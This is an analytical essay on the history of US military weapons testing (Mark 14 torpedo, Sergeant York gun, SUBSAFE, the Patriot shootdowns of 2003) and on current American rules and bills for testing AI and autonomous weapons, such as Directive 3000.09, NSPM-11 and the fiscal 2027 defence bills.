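In combat, the faults made one another harder to detect. A torpedo that passed far beneath a ship was unlikely to set off its magnetic exploder, even if the exploder worked. Early in 1942 the Bureau sent an officer to Pearl Harbor to investigate the misses, and he blamed the crews. That June, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Western Australia, fired torpedoes through fishing nets and found that they ran about 11 feet too deep. The Bureau rejected the result, so he repeated the test. On 1 August the Bureau admitted that the torpedoes ran 10 feet too deep.

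Once crews corrected for depth, more torpedoes exploded early. The crews thought this happened to about 10% of their shots, while the Bureau estimated no more than 2%. On 24 July 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic device. The submarines then relied on the exploder's contact mechanism, which was also faulty. On the same day, the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos produced explosions. Her captain kept one torpedo for the investigators. Tests at Pearl Harbor and in Chesapeake Bay then showed that a square hit created so much friction on the firing pin that the pin could fail to set off the charge, which made well-aimed torpedoes more likely to be duds.

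Matthews attributes the Bureau's long resistance largely to arrogance. The official history is more sympathetic, and the evidence was indeed ambiguous. In mid-1943 the submarine command's report listed only nine failures of the contact exploder in more than 1,800 shots. Some captains reported hits with over 60% of their torpedoes and others with under 10%, using the same equipment. Through a periscope, an early explosion could look like a hit. Lockwood's net tests settled a question that months of combat reports had left open. Anyone who plans to field software quickly and rely on users to report faults faces a similar problem, because users can report that a program crashed but often can't tell whether it was wrong about a target.

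Matthews argues that a law requiring independent operational testing would have kept the faulty torpedo out of the war. He is probably right about the depth error and the firing pin, which a modest number of live shots at real targets should have exposed. But the Navy of the 1930s might not have found the money for these tests, since each torpedo cost about $10,000. The Bureau's chief, Admiral William Blandy, eventually reached much the same view as Matthews. After more than a year and a half of war, he ordered that no torpedo device enter service until the Navy had tested it in conditions as close as possible to battle.

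### The Sergeant York gun

By the late 1970s the Army had separate test agencies, but it could still schedule their work too late to matter. The Sergeant York was an armoured vehicle with two radar-directed guns for shooting down helicopters and attack aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for about $4 billion and to field the first within six and a half years. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the Army hoped to save time by starting production before doing much of the testing. Officials thought this was safe because the vehicle combined an existing tank chassis, radar and guns.

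The parts worked badly together. In 1982 the Army's testers abandoned a seven-month reliability test because the prototype was not fit to be tested. GAO's *Statement of Henry W. Connor* (1984) describes a durability test in which the Army planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles, but fired about 3,600 rounds and drove less than 300 miles. The summary sent to Congress mentioned only that there were fewer events than planned.

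The Army ordered production in May 1982 anyway. Its contract with the manufacturer, Ford Aerospace, offered fixed prices for orders placed by certain dates, whatever the tests had shown by then. This kept costs down but gave officials a reason to ignore bad news. When GAO urged caution, the Pentagon replied that the technical risks did not justify a delay and that keeping to the schedule would save money.

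Congress created the operational test office in September 1983, while the Sergeant York programme was under way. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces the decision to another Army vehicle, the Bradley, which carries infantry into battle. The Army did not work out a full test programme until late in the Bradley's development, and the vehicle failed to meet requirements for weight, performance in water and the number of soldiers it could carry. In both programmes, the vehicle's supporters controlled when it was tested and how much outsiders heard about the tests. An independent director who reported to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense would make both harder to control. The new law came too late to block production of the Sergeant York, but the office existed in time to judge its final tests.

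Those tests took place because senior civilians in the Pentagon had lost confidence in the programme. In 1984 they stopped further orders until they had solid results, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered trials in battlefield conditions. Time put the cost of the trials at $54 million. In developmental testing, the gun met 141 of 163 contract specifications. In operational testing, it defended troops against aircraft in simulated battles. The Army had decided beforehand to count the gun as effective if air attacks destroyed 27 to 36% less of the defended force than they did when an older gun, the Vulcan, protected it. The tests produced 51 valid half-hour trials, and four groups of evaluators disagreed about the results.

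| Evaluator | Approach | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Army experimentation centre | Gave most weight to over 1,200 chances to engage aircraft, because 51 trials were few and varied | Ineffective |
| Army operational test agency | Dropped trials in which the aircraft posed no threat | Met the criteria for effectiveness, but broke down too often |
| Office of the Secretary of the Army | Used the trial results, without noting the limits of the criteria | Significantly better than the Vulcan |
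| Operational test office | Reviewed the same data independently | Marginally better than the Vulcan, ineffective and unsuitable for combat |

Assessments of the gun became more favourable as they moved up through the Army. The Pentagon told GAO that this was because more and better analysis was available by the time of the final Army assessment. That may explain part of the change, but the gun was ready for use at most 64% of the time, against a requirement of 90%, and helicopters could attack from beyond its range.

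Weinberger cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, after 64 guns had been delivered and about $1.8 billion spent. Ford Aerospace said that the gun had met the Army's contractual specifications (Los Angeles Times, 1985). It had met most of them, and its warranty covered only those specifications. They described how the gun should perform on a test range, and meeting them did not show that it could protect troops from a helicopter.

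The deciding evaluation's independence from the Army mattered because the Army wanted to carry on. A retired general told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the service had recommended finishing production because it had already committed most of the money for the third year. But the operational test office could not have cancelled the gun without a secretary willing to listen and a Congress that had attached conditions to the funds. This combination was rare. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984), which used the gun's other name, called it the first weapon cancelled during production since an Army helicopter 15 years earlier.

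The Sergeant York gun failed for reasons beyond haste. GAO compared it with the Multiple Launch Rocket System, which the Army bought under a similar accelerated plan and fielded in just over six years. The rocket launcher was a simpler weapon that did not have to find and track its own moving targets. Its plan also left time for a final operational test before full production, unlike the original plan for the Sergeant York.

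Cancelling the gun did not give the troops a better one. Over three decades the Army cancelled four successive weapons meant for this job, at a total cost of more than $6.7 billion, according to FAS's *M247 Sergeant York DIVAD*. The Army could manage without a better gun in peacetime, but in a war officials would feel much more pressure to accept a marginal improvement.

### SUBSAFE

The Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is probably the best American example of discipline that lasted. The Navy created it after the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard, 17 of them civilians.

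The Navy had evidence of bad pipe joints in the submarine Thresher before it was lost. About 3,000 of its brazed joints were exposed to the full pressure of the sea. According to *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), shipyard workers had inspected 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the work did not delay the ship. Of those, 14% were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine, but Thresher still went to sea. The exact cause of the loss is unknown, but the Navy believes that a joint failed and that spray from the leak then shut down the reactor. Ice probably blocked the system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

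The Navy set up SUBSAFE within two months and gave it the narrow purpose of keeping water out and making sure a flooded submarine can surface. Workers must record and sign for each job on the parts that serve this purpose. Officials may not certify a submarine without that evidence, however good the work was. The programme manager presents the evidence in the presence of an engineering authority and a safety office, neither of which answers to the manager. Any of the three can stop the certification until the problem is resolved. Workers who later open a certified system must document the repair and restore the system to its certified condition. A similar rule for targeting software would require new evidence each time the supplier retrained the model.

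From 1915 to 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 20 more in the next 60 years, but it lost only one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023), from the command that runs SUBSAFE, confirms that no certified submarine had been lost 60 years after Thresher sank. Three certified submarines have returned to port after serious collisions, according to EB Landing's *Lessons from the Loss of the USS Thresher (SSN 593)* (2022), though this is a submarine builder praising its own workers.

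The whole improvement can't be credited to SUBSAFE, because the earlier period included two world wars and submarines changed enormously over the century. The loss of Scorpion is weak evidence either way. Sullivan testified that the programme would not have prevented it, but NAVSEA describes the cause as unknown. The best evidence in the programme's favour is that its rules address the specific faults that investigators found in Thresher. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute, based on records that the Navy released after a lawsuit, concludes that SUBSAFE could have prevented the Thresher disaster.

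After about 20 years without losing a certified submarine, the Navy reviewed the programme and found that discipline had slipped. People had become complacent and were starting to treat the standards as goals. The Navy created the independent safety office in 1985, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the review more urgent. The Navy now trains staff every year with a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Designers and senior managers often go to sea on the first trials of the boats they are responsible for.

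SUBSAFE's task is also easier than testing military AI, because water pressure at a given depth is the same every year. An enemy can study a target recogniser for weaknesses and change how its own vehicles look, so a checklist for the recogniser would go out of date much sooner.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air defence system had been tested for decades when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and it did its main job well. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriots protected. Patriots engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. But they also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

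On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) traces the mistake to very broad classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. The descending jet met these criteria.

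Several safeguards then failed together. The battery sent the Tornado an electronic "friend or foe" query but got no reply, probably because a power fault had disabled the aircraft's equipment without warning the crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler kind of query. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and little information about the surrounding airspace.

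A person still made the decision to fire. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, without concentrating on false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

In the other shootdown, a Patriot killed Nathan White, a Navy F/A-18 pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). This time the system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. In a separate near miss, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

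The Defense Science Board found that the batteries' operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. This would make sense under heavy missile attack, when people could not keep up. But in Iraq there were about 41,000 coalition flights and nine missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, so even a tiny error rate would put friendly aircraft among the targets. Two of the 11 targets in the Board's account were friendly.

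An error this rare would have been hard to find through ordinary testing. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. To be 95% confident that the true rate was lower than that, testers would have had to watch about 60,000 friendly flights without a single shootdown, because (1 − 1/20,000)^60,000 is about 5%. That is more flights than the campaign had. The figure is rough, since many flights never came near a Patriot. Testers could more easily have checked the conditions that made the error likely, such as a silent friendly aircraft descending towards a battery that had lost contact with its headquarters.

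The Board wrote that the friend-or-foe equipment had already performed poorly in many training exercises. It was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. When the task force finished its work in June 2004, more than a year after the shootdowns, it was still recommending that the military find the fault and fix it. It also called for more operator control, which would need new software, displays and training. The planned successor system would not fully replace Patriot until about 2015.

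*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) treats the shootdowns as a warning about the large language models that the Pentagon now wants to field within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry point out that Patriot was a mature system with one main task, while language models are neither mature nor narrow. The comparison seems fair, but the Army had years to notice that Patriot crews were learning to trust a classifier in conditions it had not been set up for, so a lack of time was not the problem.

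### The same automation in the Navy

The Navy's Aegis system also tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides interceptors towards them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares it with Patriot. Both systems let operators identify each radar track by hand or have the computer do it. Both can pick out threats and leave the firing to a person, or fire on their own at targets that meet set criteria unless a person stops them. The two offer nearly the same levels of automation, except that Aegis divides automatic identification into three functions that the crew can switch on separately, while Patriot has a single automatic identification mode.

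The Army and Navy use these similar machines very differently. CSET describes the Army's practice with Patriot as a bias towards the system, and attributes the contrast with the Navy to doctrine, training and certification. The level of automation alone therefore does not determine how much people will defer to a system. An approval based only on the equipment would miss this difference, along with any later change in training that made crews more trusting.

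The Navy's record does not show that it has solved the problem. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. CSET warns that mishaps can still happen even where an organisation works to reduce automation bias. The two services also work in different conditions. A cruiser carries its captain and its own command centre, while the battery that shot down the Tornado was partly cut off from its headquarters. There have been too few accidents to tell how much of the difference in outcomes comes from training.

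Jeffrey Ding (2024) disputes the emphasis on culture. He studied four military cases involving software, including the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, and argues that earlier choices by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to how the software raised the risk of accidents. He accepts that operators also made errors. The Tornado case supports both accounts. Better training might have made the crew wait, but someone had also chosen criteria so broad that the system classified a jet as a missile. If Ding is right, testers need to have soldiers try the software while engineers can still change it cheaply.

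### Who tested, and who paid for failure

Discipline held best where someone outside the programme could insist that its faults be acknowledged. Lockwood used the Mark 14 torpedo but had not designed it. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped to develop its magnetic exploder, kept his submarines in the south-west Pacific using the exploder until spring 1944, long after Nimitz had ordered his own submarines to stop. The outsider can belong to the same organisation. SUBSAFE's safety office is in the same Navy command as the engineers it audits, and it works because the programme manager can't overrule it.

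Realistic trials exposed the torpedo's depth error and the Sergeant York's weakness against helicopters, after less realistic tests had missed them. The exercises before the Iraq war were also realistic enough to reveal the friend-or-foe failures, but the military went to war without fixing the fault. Realistic testing is therefore of little use unless someone is required to act on the results.

These institutions all wanted their weapons to work, as Horowitz would expect, but they seem to have corrected failures much faster when the failures hurt their own people. When Thresher sank, the Navy's submarine builders lost one of their most advanced boats and some of their shipyard colleagues. The torpedo engineers in Newport lost nothing comparable when a Mark 14 failed, although submarine crews risked their lives to fire it. The Patriot crew faced death if they ignored a real anti-radiation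 missile, while a false alarm endangered airmen from another service or country.

The Sergeant York is an exception. The Army had suffered no disaster with it and wanted to keep it, so the pressure to stop came from Congress and the secretary of defense. Control over funding can apparently create some of the pressure that a disaster created for submarine safety, provided that the people who control the funding see honest results.

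These patterns come from a handful of cases whose outcomes we already know, so they are better treated as things to look for than as laws. The cases also differ in how obvious the failure was, which may matter for AI. Nobody can doubt that something failed when a submarine sinks with everyone aboard, but the Bureau of Ordnance could blame a missed torpedo shot on the captain. A military could as easily blame a wrong target on the officer who approved the software's recommendation.

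## American rules for testing AI and autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is a modern counterpart to Admiral Blandy's wartime order that the Navy test every torpedo device in near-battle conditions. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic tests of autonomous weapon systems and, for some of them, review by senior officials. It covers less military AI than people often assume. In 2026, both the Pentagon and the White House pressed for AI to reach troops faster.

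### Where the directive draws the line

The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets on its own, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and rank possible targets, time its shot and steer itself, but it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

The imagined anti-tank missile is semi-autonomous if a soldier has seen a column of enemy tanks and fires so that only that column is likely to be in view when the camera switches on. It is autonomous if the soldier fires towards a wood that may or may not hide tanks, because the directive does not accept a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank, as a selected group. The image recogniser is the same in both cases, though the shot at the column is safer because fewer other objects are likely to be in view. A missile intended for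 both uses needs the senior review. If the Army declares that troops will fire it only at targets they have already chosen, it does not need the review, but commanders may not then use it to search for targets without approval.

The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The quoted phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence act, quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service. In her reading, a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

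The 2023 revision changed the procedure more than the limits. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, with a new flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the review. Before the revision, Michael Horowitz told the same outlet that the directive's fundamental approach remained sound. Klare (2023) thought the new version was meant to make autonomous weapons easier to field by clarifying how to get them approved. Both could be right, since a clear procedure is easier to pass and harder to skip by accident. The definition also changed slightly, from "human operator" in the 2012 text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, to "operator" in the new one. This matters little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

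### The tests it requires

The directive's testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever acquisition pathway a programme uses and whether or not it is on the oversight list. This formally closes a gap in the faster pathways, because even a middle-tier prototype that the operational test office never reviews must go through developmental and operational testing. The directive also counts prototypes that troops use in operations as fielded. But if a weapon is not on the oversight list, the service that wants it also judges the weapon's tests.

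Those tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts and takes realistic countermeasures. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new data. Quick reprogramming would help if the enemy welded cages to its tanks and the missile's recogniser could no longer identify them. Designing for frequent changes also adds to the work of retesting.

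The directive sets no pass mark. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, which does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. It gives no way to decide whether hitting the wrong object once in 50 shots would be acceptable for the missile. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive contains none. A single number would be hard to choose, because an error rate that is tolerable in a desert tank battle could be terrible in a town.

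### Retesting after a change

Engineers will keep changing the software after the initial operational test. The directive requires "appropriate" testing of any change to show that critical safety features have not got worse, and it calls for automated tests wherever feasible. The more specific rules depend on the weapon's operating states, which for the missile might be searching, tracking, diving and aborting. If engineers add a state in which the missile circles and waits, that state needs its own tests. A change to the rules for moving between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

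Retraining the recogniser could change which shapes the missile dives at without adding a state or altering any rule for moving between states. The general duty to test changes still covers this, as does the service's separate duty to watch for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for more tests. But the specific triggers suit software whose behaviour an engineer can draw as a diagram, and a trained network's behaviour can't be drawn that way. Someone therefore has to decide case by case how much retesting a new version needs.

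The directive mostly lets the operational test office decide what data the service collects after the initial test and how far it retests new operating states. Weakening the office would therefore weaken the rule. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funds by two-thirds.

### The senior review

If an autonomous weapon needs the senior review, three officials must approve it before formal development, which for a major programme starts at milestone B. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

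Before development, the officials verify that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check for test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, that trained operators can understand it, and that the service is monitoring for changes that could cause failures. By then the legal review must be complete.

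The text requires tests to "assess" performance and reliability but does not require any particular result. As with the statute on operational testing, officials could read a bad report and approve the weapon anyway. The explicit check on risks to non-targets appears only in the list for development, before anyone has measured the finished weapon's errors. The final legal review covers civilians, but the lawyers depend on what the testers measured.

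The requirement for several signatures resembles SUBSAFE, where any of three authorities can hold up a submarine's certification. But one of SUBSAFE's three authorities is a safety office, while none of the senior officials who review autonomous weapons is a tester. The operational test office has only a representative on the working group that supports them. Two of the reviewers run research and purchasing, so they have some stake in delivering weapons. The policy chief and the vice chairman probably have less. The review does at least prevent a service from approving its own autonomous weapon without outsiders knowing.

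The Pentagon appears to have published no count of reviews, approvals or refusals. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, the fiscal 2025 defence act does require annual reports to the congressional defence committees until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that skipped the review under a waiver. Even a published count would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that the services build few autonomous weapons, design them to fit the exemptions, or decide for themselves that a weapon is only semi-autonomous. The working group advises on whether a weapon is semi-autonomous when a service asks it to.

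A new version of an approved weapon needs another review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" enough to put it outside the earlier approval. A missile approved for use against tanks in open country would probably need a new review before the Army used it against trucks in a city. A long series of small retrainings is harder to judge, because together they could produce a target recogniser that the officials never considered.

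### Exemptions and the urgent-need waiver

Many weapons with some autonomy are exempt from the senior review. These include semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a microwave beam that stalls a boat's engine.

The other exemptions are for defence. A system supervised by an operator may select and engage "materiel" targets without the review when it protects a base or a crewed vehicle from an attack that is very sudden or comes in large numbers. Another exemption covers supervised systems that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles on operations. There is good reason for these exemptions, since incoming missiles leave people little time to choose targets one by one. But the Patriot batteries of 2003 were doing roughly this job when they shot down two friendly aircraft, and a similar system would probably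 be exempt today. Both aircraft had people inside, but they still count as materiel. The exemption relies on supervision to catch the software's mistakes, and supervision failed to do that in Iraq.

Exempt weapons must still go through the directive's testing. The acquisition chief must also ensure that Pentagon guidance requires services to record why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines and unarmed vehicles, among other things.

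The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need if one of the officials who conduct the review requests it. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the service must still test the weapon and have lawyers examine it.

Since December 2025, section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act has given the Pentagon 30 days to notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver. The unclassified notice must give the Pentagon's reasons, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is expected to last. The committees cannot veto the waiver, and the weapon may already be in use when the notice arrives. Basumallik and colleagues also found that nothing requires an update if a waiver outlasts its expected duration. They suggest that Congress require one, so that a temporary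 waiver cannot run for years without Congress being told.

### Software that recommends targets

Suppose a program scans drone video and intelligence reports and gives a planning staff a ranked list of 200 buildings. An officer approves 40, and aircraft bomb them. Directive 3000.09 does not require anyone to test the program, because it is a decision-support system and not a weapon. The bombs do not count as autonomous, because they go where the officer sent them. A mistake in the list can still kill as many people as a mistake in a missile's image recogniser.

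Yet the directive does cover the same job when a weapon does it, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes cueing possible targets to an operator and prioritizing them. Engineers who build that function into an air defence battery have to test it in realistic conditions, but they don't have to if they put it in a separate program at headquarters. The directive takes its meaning of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. An official might argue that the headquarters program is part of the weapon it serves, but no one is required to read the directive that way.

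Members of Congress noticed the gap during the war with Iran. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a clause in the House committee's fiscal 2027 defence bill that would make the Pentagon set or revise rules for AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including planning and target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said a conventional planning staff includes many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan.

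*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes a more radical change. The Pentagon would treat the software kill chain, the linked steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. It would have to update its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, write the new definition into regulation, and change its doctrine and training to match.

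This change to the definition would have a large effect on testing, because testers would have to examine how the software, operators and weapons behave together, which separate tests of each part can miss. It would have less effect on the senior review. As long as an officer selected each target, the chain would count as semi-autonomous and remain exempt from that review, even if the officer approved everything on the screen. To deal with automation bias, the Pentagon would need to change the exemption too.

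In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article for the legal site Just Security, Tan (2026) argues for a smaller update on practical grounds, even though nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Different offices update the programs in a kill chain at different times, so it would be hard to say which version senior officials had approved. A wide definition could also bring in weather and mapping software, and overloaded reviewers would be tempted to approve everything. It would probably be better to require realistic testing of any software that recommends targets, and to keep the senior review for a smaller group of systems.

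### Guidance for the testers

Directive 3000.09 leaves detailed testing methods to other documents. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the standards for developmental testing, and the operational test office oversees those for operational testing. The chief digital and AI officer, who promotes the department's use of AI, also issues guidance on how to test it.

The main document for developmental testing is the guidebook on AI-enabled systems that the Pentagon issued in February 2025. It is advisory, so programme managers can ignore it without a waiver.

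The operational test office's December 2024 manual, DoD Manual 5000.101, covers both AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A targeting program on the oversight list could therefore come under the manual even though Directive 3000.09 does not cover that program. A manual is also stronger than a guidebook because it sets procedures that programs are supposed to follow. But it is still department policy, and officials could cut it back without asking Congress. Its practical effect also depends on how many programs are on the oversight list and how many staff are left to read their test plans.

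### Thirty days from release to use

The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 lists testing among the "blockers" that slow the adoption of AI. It sets up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements. Under the strategy, the department should have new models in use within 30 days of their public release. Basumallik and colleagues quote its central judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

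One argument for testing quickly is that if a new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one, a delay keeps the worse model in use for longer. Thirty days is long enough to run a model through a large set of questions with known answers, if someone has already written questions for the intended use. It is probably too short to watch ordinary troops work with the model in an exercise, find out where they trust it too much, fix the problem and test again.

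The board may matter more than the deadline, because the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, the operational test manual and the system-safety standard are all non-statutory. As the strategy is worded, the board could waive even the tests that the directive's own urgent-need waiver leaves in place. The Pentagon should still have to notify the defence committees when it waives the directive, but section 1061 does not cover the manual. Scharre feared that officials who believe they are in a race would cut tests, and the board now has the power to do so. A record of the tests it has waived would be much better evidence of its effect than the strategy's wording.

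### The White House memorandum

President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), is somewhat friendlier to testing. Signed on 5 June 2026, it tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and to make the most advanced models available "without delay". It also requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of the AI that national security agencies use, and the AI must be suited to its intended use. (Another clause directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.)

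The memorandum defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including those "outside intended operating conditions". Directive 3000.09 is less demanding, requiring testers only to check that AI is robust according to its design requirements. But the memorandum does not set a minimum score, specify which office must run the tests, or set a penalty for skipping them. It also proposes an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money.

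The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, but no revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The fiscal 2024 defence act requires a briefing to the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so they should learn of a revision even if it is not published. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the best guide to the rules. Annual review suits a technology that changes this quickly, but it also gives each administration a regular chance to loosen the directive.

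A separate order gave agencies until 3 October, 120 days, to produce standard methods for testing AI. It is unclear whether these methods exist. The memorandum requires only that the agencies send them to two senior officials for review, with publication "where appropriate", so the public might not learn of a missed deadline. The Pentagon's part goes through the director of the National Security Agency, and the order mentions high-security AI systems in particular. The methods may therefore focus more on testing whether an enemy can break into a system than on whether it picks the right targets. A third order gave officials 90 days to write a policy on the use of AI in national security systems generally. This could do more for decision-support systems, because the policy would apply whether or not the software counts as a weapon.

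### What Congress has enacted

The fiscal 2026 defence act loosened the rules by creating the alternative testing pathway, but it also required the Pentagon to develop a common way of assessing AI.

Under section 1533, a team led by the chief digital and AI officer must write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures. The depth of each assessment must depend on the risk of the final use, which is sensible for general-purpose models.

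The timetable is slow, though. The framework is due in June 2027 and the assessments of major systems in January 2028, almost two years after the AI strategy set its 30-day expectation. By then the Pentagon could have replaced its models many times. Congress also let the Pentagon set the standards and defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year. A targeting program that 40 planners use in one headquarters would not count as major, however they used it. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

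Section 1535 orders a steering committee of senior officials to write a policy for evaluating and limiting the risks of more advanced AI, with a report due on 31 January 2027. The act gives the committee no staff or budget of its own, and by mid-2026 there was no public sign that it had met. Section 1513 requires a framework for the security of AI systems, including protection against tampering with their data. Congress told the Pentagon to weigh that protection against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

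### The fiscal 2027 bills

The Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 bill, which it finished on 10 June 2026, would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would codify the senior review and set criteria for testing. The operational test office would have to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Systems would have to let operators intervene, and would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

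The records and the repository may be the most useful part. After the torpedo failures and the Patriot shootdowns, investigators struggled to separate the machine's errors from the crew's, and a log of what the software selected and why would make that easier. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. It is still open to autonomous weapons. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Senate Armed Services Committee lists permission for a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems among the bill's reforms.

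Writing the review into law would stop a secretary from abolishing it by memorandum. It would also make mistakes harder to correct, which is a problem when the technology changes every few months. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could let detailed rules expire after a year or two unless it renews them. They also note that the Senate text does not directly address the existing urgent-need waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

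The House Armed Services Committee approved a lighter approach than the Senate's on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). Its bill would give the Pentagon a year from enactment to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The updated policy would have to include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and can stop each use of force. The two approaches would work well together, because the Senate's bill contains more on how weapons must perform, while the House's has a clause on planning software that covers the systems Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

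Both committees also addressed ordinary testing. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has a section on improving the alternative testing pathway and another that would withhold some funds until the Pentagon reports on the software pathway and revises how it runs that pathway. The House Armed Services Committee proposed regional test hubs and a central repository of test facilities, which could relieve a shortage of places to test.

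The bill was still not law in early December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, includes sections on the alternative pathway and the test hubs. Another section covers the operational test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, possibly because the office took its public reports offline. The proposals on autonomous weapons and targeting software will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the act that the president signs. The table sets out the main requirements as they stood before any such act.

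| Requirement | Legal basis | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial operational testing before a major programme goes beyond low-rate production | Statute: Title 10, section 4171 | Congress, which has exempted programmes on the alternative testing pathway |
| Developmental and operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The secretary of defense and apparently the Barrier Removal Board; the urgent-need waiver does not cover it |
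| Retesting after changes | Directive 3000.09 | As above; the operational test office directs much of the retesting |
| Senior review of certain autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The deputy secretary, for urgent military need; apparently also the board |
| Legal weapons review | Pentagon policy, including Directive 3000.09 | The secretary can rewrite the policy, but the law of war still applies |
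| Operational test manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems | Pentagon policy: Manual 5000.101 | Pentagon leaders and apparently the board |
| Developmental testing guidebook for AI | Advice only | Nobody needs a waiver |
| Testing of AI in national security agencies | Presidential memorandum: NSPM-11 | The president |
| Notice to Congress of waivers of Directive 3000.09 | Statute: fiscal 2026 defence act, section 1061 | Congress |
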